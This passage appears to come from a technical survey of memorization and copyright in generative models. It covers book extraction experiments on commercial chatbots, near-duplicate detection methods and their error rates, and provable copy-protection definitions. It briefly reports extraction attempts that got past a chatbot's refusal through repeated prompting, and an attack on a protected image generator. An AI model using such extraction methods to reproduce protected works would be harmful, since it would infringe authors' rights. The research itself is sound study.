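For whole books, they used a later book by the same author as the control. For example, Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and his *The Secret of Secrets* came out afterwards. They removed quotations of older works from each later book and found its most predictable 50-token passage. The model's chance of producing that passage ranged from about 1 in 10^27 to 1 in 10^21, depending on the book. That is equivalent to a probability of 0.29 to 0.38 for each token, so the assumed 0.3 is about right for the most predictable passage in a new book and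 too high for nearly all the others.

Any passage in the older book that scored above this level counted as memorized. By that standard, Llama 3.1 had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). The figure for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* was 31.3%, and the model had memorized almost nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

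Most of that text would never reach a user. A 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 1 in 10^21 takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts for each passage, the model would produce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. The rest of that text is still good evidence that the model trained on the book. It would matter to a court that treats the model itself as a copy, as the Munich court did, but is irrelevant to a rule about outputs.

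A suitable control doesn't always exist. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories, so a researcher would have to use another writer's mysteries as the control. A high score might then partly reflect habits of phrasing that the model had learned from Doyle's other work.

### Extracting whole books

Companies that run chatbots usually don't let outsiders see all these probabilities, so a plaintiff has to work from the text the chatbot returns. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four systems this way in August and September 2025. The systems' safeguards did not always prevent extraction. Newer models have since replaced all four.

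A long output seldom follows a book exactly, and any two long English texts share many short phrases. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a program that searches for long, nearly continuous matches:

1. It evens out differences in capitals, quotation marks and dashes, then finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share. It repeats the search on either side of that run until it has an ordered list of matching blocks.
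2. It joins neighbouring blocks if at most two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word. It then discards blocks of fewer than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them and the gaps differ by no more than three. It then discards blocks of fewer than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left, without the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

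Suppose an output matches a book for 45 words, gets one word wrong, matches another 30, replaces eight words with six different ones and then matches a final 35. Step 2 joins the first two blocks into one of 75 words. Step 3 adds the last block, which brings the total to 110, so the passage counts. If the last block had been 24 words, the total would have been 99 and the program would have discarded the whole passage. The program also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. These choices make it underestimate copying, which is sensible if the point is to prove that copying happened.

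The table shows the share of each book that they recovered. A dash means that they made no full attempt.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
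| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | – |

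These percentages come from the paper's detailed word counts. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for the first Harry Potter book (95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%, in the same order) and gives GPT-4.1's total for *A Game of Thrones* as zero. The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, yielded nothing from any system.

Gemini produced the longest near-verbatim passage from the first Harry Potter book, at 9,070 words. That is too long to be a coincidence under any plausible assumption about how predictable the text is. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, and none of the systems could continue even its opening.

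A low figure is much harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of a book, and further attempts recovered more text, so its results partly measure its safeguards. The settings also differed between systems, and most figures come from a single run, so the table doesn't rank the systems by how much they memorized. A result for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. Claude returned less than 1% of *The Da Vinci Code*, while Llama 3.1 had memorized more than two thirds of it, as measured by the other method.

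The program also does not count some borrowing that copyright law may cover. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the young knight Ser Waymar and his doomed fight in the snow but hardly any of George R.R. Martin's sentences. Ahmed and colleagues noticed plots, themes and character names in the unmatched text from all four systems. Some of that text might infringe under Judge Stein's reasoning about ChatGPT's summaries of Martin's novels, even with a recovery score of zero.

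### Counting the near misses

Exact matching also misses a good deal of copying, but near-verbatim versions are hard to count because there are so many. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Estimating their combined probability by generating outputs at random can take about 100,000 outputs per passage.

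The beam-search method of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gives a useful estimate of how likely a model is to produce a near-copy of a passage, using about as much computation as generating 20 continuations. It builds continuations one token at a time and keeps only the 20 most likely at each step. At the end, it adds up the exact probabilities of those within five edits of the original. Because it counts only continuations that qualify but misses some of them, the total can be too low but not too high.

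They applied it to OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from its training data. The table shows the share of passages that each measure counted as extracted:

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest measure found about four times as many passages as the usual test. Its looser standard does not seem to have let in many more coincidences, since rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model was trained.

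The difference was also large for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. Counting near-verbatim matches added 1,606 passages that fell below the threshold for exact matches. For 1,289 of them (80.3%), the model could not produce the exact text, because the program chose each token from the 40 most likely and at least one correct token wasn't among them. Yet the average chance of a near-verbatim version across the 1,606 passages was 8.6%, and the highest was 86.3%.

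Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. No reader would think such a change made the passage new, so an exact-match test gives the wrong result under almost any rule against imitation. The error also grows with model size. In the smallest version of Llama 2, counting near-verbatim matches added only 76 passages.

### Completing text that was missing from training

A long exact match does not prove that the same words were in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 152,000 passages that it completed exactly, each with a 25-token prefix and a 25-token suffix. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed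 about 40% of them.

They then used a stricter rule, deleting every stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the new model completed only about 1% of the passages.

Near-duplicates explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the passages that models still reproduced after deletion, and found a slightly different copy of each. The passages that models still reproduced after the strictest deletion were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that a model had reinvented a distinctive text. Their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, however, so much larger models may behave differently.

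A copying rule should distinguish a model that learned a speech from a copy with altered punctuation from one that continues a list of Roman numerals, because only the first took its output from someone else's work. The experiment therefore does little to weaken the inference that a long, distinctive match came from copying, but it shows that the model need not have seen that exact wording.

Finding no exact match for a disputed passage in the training data is a weak defence for a developer, because it doesn't show that the model produced the passage independently. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by further training models on garbled versions of recent texts, some with random capitals and others with many tokens replaced. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reconstruct one text word for word when about half the tokens in each version were random.

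Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the deletion experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on OLMo 2. It completed 74.4% of the test passages exactly, though none appeared in that form in its training data. But slightly different copies may have remained, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that models often reproduce distinctive prose by accident.

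In their paper on matched comparisons, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues counted passages as absent from the training data when near-duplicates remained in it. They prefer to count a passage as present if the data contained anything close enough to it. That definition is better for a copying rule, although Liu and colleagues had identified the near-duplicates themselves and cited them as a reason to distrust exact matching.

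The same choice affects counterfactual memorization. If x means one exact wording, deleting it made no difference to the 40% of passages that the new model still completed, so those passages would score close to zero. If x includes every near-duplicate, they could score high. A plaintiff and a developer could report opposite results from the same model by defining the deleted item differently.

### Overlap in ordinary use

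Extraction experiments start with a known text and try to get a model to produce it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as travel posts, tutorials and film reviews. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for every stretch of at least 50 characters in the answers. Depending on the model, an average of 7% to 15% of the text was part of a stretch that also appeared in the web text.

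To find out how much overlap was normal, they ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews written by people. The median text in all three groups had no overlap, but film reviews averaged over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

Models therefore repeat existing text more than people usually do, so coincidence at the human rate can't explain all the overlap. This is true on average, but a single 50-character match is very weak evidence of copying. Fifty characters is about nine words, roughly a quarter of the length of a 50-token match. Some matches were distinctive, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages, but others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any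 worse".

One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much memorization adds to the overlap. They asked models for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. So a little over half of the overlap for those events would remain even if the models had never seen coverage of them, though some of that could come from older articles on similar subjects. The estimate rests on only 20 prompts of each kind.

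About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Chance can't plausibly explain a match that long, so an ordinary user can receive copied text without trying to. But many websites republish Wikipedia, and we can't tell from the match alone which copy the model learned from.

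## Detecting near-duplicates at scale

A developer who wants to block near-copies has to check each output against the protected set before a user sees it. Comparing every output with every protected work takes too long. Ten million outputs a day and a million protected works make 10 trillion pairs a day. At a million comparisons a second, the speed that Leskovec (2025) assumes in a Stanford course on large datasets, checking one day's outputs would take nearly four months.

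Exact matching is fast because a program can look up each text in an index by its hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. But changing one comma changes the hash completely. In a test on 13,197 real chatbot prompts, reported in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), MinHash, a method that tolerates small edits, found more than five times as many duplicates as exact matching did.

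### Shingles and MinHash

Take two sentences:

- The old fox slept under the red barn.
- The old fox slept under the green barn.

A shingle is a run of consecutive words. Each sentence has six three-word shingles, from "the old fox" to "the red barn" or "the green barn". They share four, and there are eight different ones altogether. Jaccard similarity is the first number divided by the second:

J = shared shingles ÷ all different shingles = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

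The similarity score depends heavily on shingle length. For the same two sentences, it is 0.75 with single words, 0.56 with pairs and 0.33 with runs of five. A rule that forbids "80% similarity" is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify the shingle length. *PUFFER* (2026), which describes a system for removing duplicates from growing text collections, treats the definition of a shingle as part of the rule, along with the settings for the steps below.

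Books have too many shingles to store and compare in full. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, replaces each set of shingles with a short list of numbers. The program applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest result, then does the same with other hash functions. In this example, the eight shingles are ranked from 1 to 8 by four of them:

| Shingle | Sentence | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
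|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old fox | Both | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| old fox slept | Both | 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| fox slept under | Both | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| slept under the | Both | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| under the red | Red | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| the red barn | Red | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| under the green | Green | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| the green barn | Green | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| **Smallest, red sentence** | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
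| **Smallest, green sentence** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers agree for two of the four hash functions, which gives an estimate of 0.5. This works because each of the eight shingles is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two sentences agree exactly when the shingle that gets it is in both. The chance of agreement is therefore 4 in 8, which is the Jaccard similarity.

Four hash functions give a rough estimate, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J) ÷ 4), or 0.25. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of about a million Somali documents, used 64, which reduced the error to about 0.06.

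### Finding likely pairs

MinHash makes each comparison fast but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Locality-sensitive hashing does, by sorting texts so that similar ones tend to land in the same group. The program cuts each text's list of smallest numbers into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and compares two texts only if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

If two texts have similarity s, one number agrees with probability s and a whole band with probability s^r. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. So the chance of catching the pair is:

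P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five rows, the program would catch the two fox sentences 47% of the time. The last column shows the settings from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model in the OLMo series:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 rows | 26 bands of 11 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 90% |

Longer bands let far fewer dissimilar pairs through, but they miss about one pair in ten at a similarity of 0.8. The Olmo team then calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of the pairs it had caught, which removes false positives but can't recover pairs the bands missed. The team also split its 12.7 billion documents into 32 groups and searched each one separately, so this step never compared near-copies in different groups. Splitting the documents this way is reasonable for cleaning training data, but it wouldn't work for a filter that had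 to catch every near-copy.

Whole-document similarity also misses short borrowings. If a 10,000-word output contains a 200-word poem, its similarity to the poem is about 0.02. A program has to compare passages instead, and a 10,000-word text contains about 50 million possible passages. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) describes methods that group neighbouring passages with the same smallest hash, so storage grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

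Paraphrase is harder to detect. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash caught lightly paraphrased or reordered text. But a heavier paraphrase such as "Beneath the crimson barn, an elderly fox was sleeping" shares no three-word shingle with the original sentence, so its similarity is zero. A French translation would also score zero.

### Comparing pictures, sound and meaning

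SimHash compresses a work into a short code. For a text, the program turns every shingle into a string of, say, 64 bits. At each position, it counts the ones and zeros across all the shingles and keeps whichever is more common. Changing a few words rarely changes the more common bit at many positions, so near-duplicates get codes that differ in only a few bits.

A related method works on any vector. It draws random planes through the origin and records, as one bit per plane, which side the vector lies on. If two vectors are θ degrees apart, each bit agrees with probability 1 − θ/180. Vectors 36 degrees apart should agree on about 51 of 64 bits.

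A perceptual hash is a short code for how a picture looks. PDQ, which Meta released, shrinks the picture to a 64 × 64 gray grid, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and keeps 256 bits. Two pictures match if their codes differ in few enough bits.

Audio fingerprints describe how the energy in a recording is spread across pitch and time. The program audfprint finds peaks in that energy and stores them in pairs, along with the time between the two peaks. If many pairs in a query match one recording at the same time offset, the query probably comes from that recording. Background noise hides some peaks but usually leaves enough to identify the recording.

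A learned embedding, like the descriptors used to score painting style, is a vector that a neural network computes from a work. Training determines which differences between works affect the vector. A text embedding can place a paraphrase or translation close to the original, but it may also place two unrelated stories about foxes close together. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem with answers that shared a question but expressed different ideas.

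| Comparator | What it ignores | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles with MinHash | The order of distant passages | Small edits and rearranged paragraphs | Paraphrase and translation |
| SimHash of a whole work | Where each feature occurs | Small edits spread through the work | Short excerpts |
| Perceptual hash | Color and fine detail | Compression, resizing, changes of brightness | Cropping and rotation |
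| Audio fingerprint | File format and moderate noise | Excerpts of the same recording | Changes of pitch or speed, and new performances |
| Learned embedding | Differences that training treated as unimportant | Many paraphrases, translations and crops | Works that appear as a small part of something else |

### Measured error rates

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 35 of these methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. All three work for a company that makes provenance software, though it developed none of the methods. For pictures, they built a library of 98,985 product photographs and altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways. They set each threshold so that about one in 10 million comparisons with an unrelated picture would produce a match.

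At that threshold PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. DINOv2, a general-purpose image embedding, found 65.0%, and the winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest found 75.5%. These are averages, and results varied widely with the type of alteration. Nearly every method could handle compression and resizing. But when Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to the central 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the original first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 did so 91% of the time. When they pasted a picture at half size onto another photograph, the best method found 58% of the originals and the perceptual hashes found none.

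The audio test used 1,000 registered music and speech recordings in an index of 6,350. Chromaprint, NMFP and audfprint identify particular recordings, while CLAP is an embedding of how a recording sounds in general. The first three rows show how often the right recording ranked first. The last two apply a threshold meant to produce false matches for 1% of unregistered queries.

| | Chromaprint | audfprint | NMFP | CLAP |
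|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second music excerpt | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Pitch raised by two semitones | 1% | 7% | 6% | 91% |
| Simulated re-recording | 45% | 85% | 100% | 23% |
| All altered copies, with threshold | 70% | 66% | 86% | 39% |
| False matches, with threshold | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

NMFP may lead partly because its developers trained it on music from the same collection. The re-recording row gives results for a simulation of playing a recording aloud and recording it again. A singer's cover version, by contrast, is a new performance, usually with different timing and often in another key, so these fingerprints would be a poor way to enforce a rule about melodies.

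Applying SimHash to the whole Chromaprint fingerprint made short excerpts much harder to match. Chromaprint alone found every five-second excerpt of a 30-second track, but the SimHash code found only 10% of them.

A threshold that works in calibration may fail on new material. For video, the researchers again aimed for false matches on 1% of unregistered queries, but the actual rate on new clips was 3.2% to 6.8%, depending on the method. They had only 20 unregistered clips for calibration, and many of the clips came from the same few films.

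### Why small error rates produce many errors

Suppose a developer screens 10 million outputs a day and one in 10,000 breaks the rule. The comparator catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

| | Forbidden outputs | Innocent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

Only 9% of the flags are correct. If the developer blocks everything flagged, about ten users lose an innocent output for every near-copy it stops. Having people review the flags instead, at two minutes each, would take about 366 hours of work a day. Detecting every forbidden output would catch only ten more a day. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about half the flags would then be correct.

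A large protected set makes a low false positive rate harder to achieve. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a billion per comparison, and the developer compares each output with a billion protected items. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent output matches at least one item is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

To get back to falsely matching only 0.1% of innocent outputs, the developer would need a false match rate of about one in a trillion. Real comparisons aren't independent, so if a few plain pictures each match thousands of others, the errors fall on fewer outputs, but the average is still one false match per output.

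A false positive rate of one in a trillion is hard to check. Kazempourradi and colleagues calibrated their image thresholds on about 2.7 billion comparisons, which were still too few to establish a rate below one in 100 million. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) calculated the false positive rate of its hash, DinoHash, from a formula because the rate was too small to measure.

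Such formulas can be badly wrong if they treat the codes of unrelated pictures as random bits. Two random 64-bit codes are identical about once in 18 quintillion comparisons. When Kazempourradi and colleagues compared queries with pictures the queries weren't taken from, two common 64-bit hashes gave identical codes more than once in 100 million comparisons.

#### Near-copies in the protected set

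Most false matches in those tests were between pictures that looked alike, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. The researchers had removed or grouped most of these near-copies before setting their main thresholds. When they put them back and counted matches between them as errors, they had to set much stricter thresholds. At those thresholds, SSCD, an embedding trained to detect copies, found 24% of altered pictures instead of 73%, and PDQ found 21% instead of 50%.

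The researchers also tried confirming each match by lining up small details in the two pictures, but this didn't solve the problem. With false matches held to the same level in calibration, the smaller DINOv2 found 60.9% of altered copies with the extra check and 61.2% without it. The phone cases share small details as well as their general appearance, so the check wrongly confirms that they match.

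What a rule protects can therefore matter more than which comparator enforces it. Matching another phone case with the same design is correct if the rule protects the artwork, but a false positive if it protects only one photograph.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Even a perfect duplicate detector could not determine whether an output is forbidden. Any such detector would have flagged the 1,309 identical phone listings in Feist v. Rural, but they were unprotected facts. A similarity score also can't show whether the user had a licence or was writing a parody.

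The same problem arises in music. *Collateral Damage*, an article on European copyright law, points out that anyone may use basic elements such as chords, scales and rhythms, but that proving a borrowed part lacks originality is difficult in practice. *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity* criticizes tests that ask people whether two songs "sound similar", because people have very different ideas of similarity.

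An obvious fix is to give common features less weight. In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) propose using generative models to score how generic parts of a work are. They offer the scores as evidence for courts and don't want to automate copyright decisions. This is sensible, because how common something is doesn't determine whether the law protects it. The made-up entries that Rural planted in its directory were unique, but courts usually don't protect invented facts if their author presented them as true. Copyright may still protect a famous lyric that appears on thousands of websites.

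### Measuring how much the original helps

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, measure how much easier it is to produce the later work with the original than without it. The plaintiff submits the shortest computer program she can find that outputs the later work, *y*, using the original, *x*. The defendant submits the shortest one he can find that outputs *y* without the protected parts of *x*. Both programs may use the background for free, which includes facts, unprotected parts of both works and other relevant material. The score, called derivation similarity, is the difference in cost:

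derivation similarity = cost without *x* − cost with *x*

cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

The second term discourages programs that simply try every possible text until they reach the right one.

Suppose Beth's 1,000-word story is identical to Adam's. At Claude Shannon's estimate of about 11.8 bits per English word, a program that writes it from scratch needs about 11,800 bits. One that copies Adam's story might need 100, so the score, which is the number of bits saved by copying, is about 11,700. If Beth changed 100 of the words, listing the changes would add around 2,200 bits to the copying program and lower the score to about 9,500. Rearranging the chapters would hardly lower the score, because the copying program would need only a short instruction to reorder them. This is an advantage over counting edits, which reordering or translation easily defeats.

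The method also gives a sensible answer in Feist. Rural's listings are unprotected, so both programs can use them without adding to their length. Access to the rest of the directory therefore shortens the program very little, and the score is close to zero. In Rosenthal v. Kalpakian (1971), a jeweller claimed copyright in a jewelled bee pin. Scheffler and colleagues point out that the bee's shape and the sizes of the jewels largely determine how the jewels fit together. A short packing program could therefore produce the arrangement without the original, so even an identical pin would score low.

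Some evidence suggests that a related measure matches human judgment. *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* describes studies in which Pearce and Müllensiefen trained a statistical model on one melody and measured how well it predicted another. The results correlated very highly with listeners' similarity ratings. But the studies compared each pop melody only with altered versions of itself, which is easier than comparing two separately written songs.

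Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so the score depends on the skill of each side's programmers. Courts would have to set the threshold. The two sides also have to agree on the background before they start, although what counts as unprotected is often their main dispute. In Altai, for example, most of the analysis concerned which similarities to filter out.

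In every case that Scheffler and colleagues analyze in detail, the court found no infringement and the estimated score is low, so it is unclear whether the scores would separate winning claims from losing ones.

The test seems especially weak for short melodies. A twelve-note tune on eight pitches can be written in only 36 bits, about the same as three English words. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that a difference no bigger than a short phrase should not count as infringement, which would leave most such tunes unprotected. The repeated phrases in "He's So Fine" would probably score low too, because a program needs to store each phrase only once, yet George Harrison lost the lawsuit over that song.

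The score doesn't measure copying, either. If Beth had written her story without seeing Adam's, the score would still be about 11,700. A court that used the score in a copyright case would need separate evidence of where her story came from.

### Measuring distance from the ordinary

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, use an image generator to estimate what is ordinary. To score a picture of Mario, the video-game character, they ask the generator for many pictures of "a mustachioed character" and average their distances from Mario:

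originality of *c* = (d(*c*, *y*₁) + … + d(*c*, *y*ₙ)) ÷ n

Here *c* is the picture, the *y*s are the generated samples, and the distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Mario scores high against this prompt because few of the samples look like him. He scores lower against a prompt that describes his red hat and blue overalls, so the result depends on who chooses the prompt.

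The same calculation can make outputs less distinctive if the system generates several pictures and returns the one with the lowest average distance from the rest. Chiba-Okabe and Su use this selection step in their method, PREGen. A language model first removes names and telltale details from the user's request, then writes 20 variations of it. The image generator draws each variation, with an instruction to avoid the character and keywords associated with that character.

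They tested PREGen with 50 well-known characters and three image generators. An AI model judged whether each character had appeared. The table shows how many of the 50 did, averaged over three runs, with the range across the generators:

| Request | No protection | Rewriting and avoidance only | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's name | 28.0–41.3 | 1.3–6.7 | 0.3–3.3 |
| A description of about 50 words | 13.3–13.7 | 0.7–1.3 | 0–1.0 |

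Most of the reduction in resemblance came from rewriting the request and telling the generator what to avoid. When users typed a character's name, choosing the most typical picture roughly halved the remaining resemblances, and cut them by more than half for two of the generators. When users typed a description, too few resemblances remained to show much difference. The researchers also gave both methods the name of the character to avoid, which a real system might not have. Earlier work suggests that a language model can usually identify the name, but this is easier for Batman than for a character from a little-known comic.

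Chiba-Okabe and Su tested only pictures of characters, and they found that the method can backfire. "Italian plumber" is so strongly associated with Mario that a generator given that prompt may draw him most of the time. Mario then becomes the typical picture and gets a low originality score, so the system selects him. This is Sag's Snoopy problem again, because the more consistently a model has learned to draw a protected character, the less original that character appears by this measure.

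## Training methods that limit copying

PREGen makes a picture less distinctive after an image generator has learned to draw Mario. The opposite approach limits how much a model's behavior can depend on any one protected work, without judging the outputs. If the limit is strict enough, the model is hardly more likely to reproduce the work than a model that never had access to it. This suits a rule against copying, because copyright law permits independent creation.

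### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, gave the first mathematical definition of this kind, which they call near access-freeness. For each protected work c, they compare the developer's model with a "safe" model trained without access to c. The developer's model is k-near access-free if no output is more than 2^k times as likely from it as from the safe model. It follows that, for any prompt:

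chance of producing something similar to c ≤ 2^k × the safe model's chance of doing so

When k is 0, access to the work adds no risk, and when k is 10, access multiplies the risk by up to 1,024. Even that increase may be harmless, because Llama 3.1's chance of producing the most predictable passage in a book it hadn't trained on was at most about 1 in 10^21, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 1 in 10^18. The bound also holds however similarity is judged, because it covers every set of outputs that someone might count as similar.

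Vyas and colleagues train only two models, although the definition, like counterfactual memorization, seems to require a separate one for every protected work. The developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For each protected work, one of the two models is then safe, because it was trained without that work. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 100%.

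Suppose each model has memorized one poem and otherwise behaves identically:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| First ordinary answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Second ordinary answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The bound on k depends on how far apart the two models are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, here (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.5. The bound is:

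k ≤ −log₂(1 − total variation distance) = −log₂(0.5) = 1

The risk is therefore at most twice that of the safe model. In this example, only the ordinary answers become twice as likely, and the combined model never produces either poem. At a distance of 0.99, the combined model could be up to 100 times as likely as the safe model to produce a given output.

Vyas and colleagues also tested a version that starts from a model trained on all the data. They added copies of two pictures to a standard collection of small photographs until the copies made up about 2% of it, and the resulting model reproduced both pictures. They then discarded any output that this model was more than 2^500 times as likely to generate as either half-data model. That removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 pictures from the protected model was a copy. They estimate that a safe model's chance of generating a particular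 picture exactly is around 1 in 2^7,680, so even a chance 2^500 times as large would be tiny. The estimate doesn't cover pictures that are merely similar.

The combined text model predicted the next token slightly better than either of the models it came from. But each of those had trained on only half the data, so the comparison doesn't show what a developer loses by splitting the data.

### How a protected model can still copy

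*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still output its training data word for word. One proof uses a training algorithm that stores each work under a summary of its ideas, so that typing the summary returns the work. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so the prompt contains nothing protected.

Suppose only model 1 was trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and somebody types a summary of the book's advice. Model 1 always returns the book, so it gives every other output a probability of zero. Model 2 gives the book a tiny probability, as it does any text. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything except the book, and rescaling the results to total 100% makes the book the only possible output. The bound still holds, but the two models differ so much on this prompt that k is enormous and the bound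 excludes nothing.

Requiring a small k for every prompt doesn't rule out copying, because a user can send many prompts. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the developer's model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of a stored story, "2" with the second, and so on. Each answer is at most twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so k is 1. A user who asks for the bits in order gets the whole story. At 11.8 bits a word, a 1,000-word story would take about 11,800 prompts.

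No developer would build either system, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may often help in practice. He also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected in roughly this way. Prompted with a picture's original caption, the generator produced an infringing copy 0.40% of the time. When the attackers made repeated attempts and kept the closest result, the rate rose to 13.64%. The version they tested kept a fixed share of the outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold such as 2^500, and the original guarantee doesn't cover it. Cohen considers this difference important but still regards the results as strong evidence of a weakness.

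Cohen calls a training algorithm "tainted" if one fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work in the data, can extract a copy of a training work more than 99% of the time. The procedure must succeed on any training data, so the user can't be the source of the copied wording, since nobody knows the wording of every work that might have been in the data. Both systems above are tainted, so near access-freeness alone is not enough to protect an innocent user.

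### Clean rooms and blameless users

Cohen bases his alternative on a practice from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but doesn't let them see the original. If their version resembles the original, the company can show that they didn't copy it.

His definition imagines the same user in two situations. In the real one, the user works with a model trained on all the data. In the clean room, the developer has first removed one protected work and everything derived from it, then retrained the model. Two numbers describe the risk:

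- β is the most that a user's chance of copying the missing work may be in the clean room, whichever work the developer removed. It also limits the chance of copying protected works that were never in the data. A user who stays within these limits is "blameless".
- κ is the most that a blameless user's chance of copying any protected work may be in the real situation.

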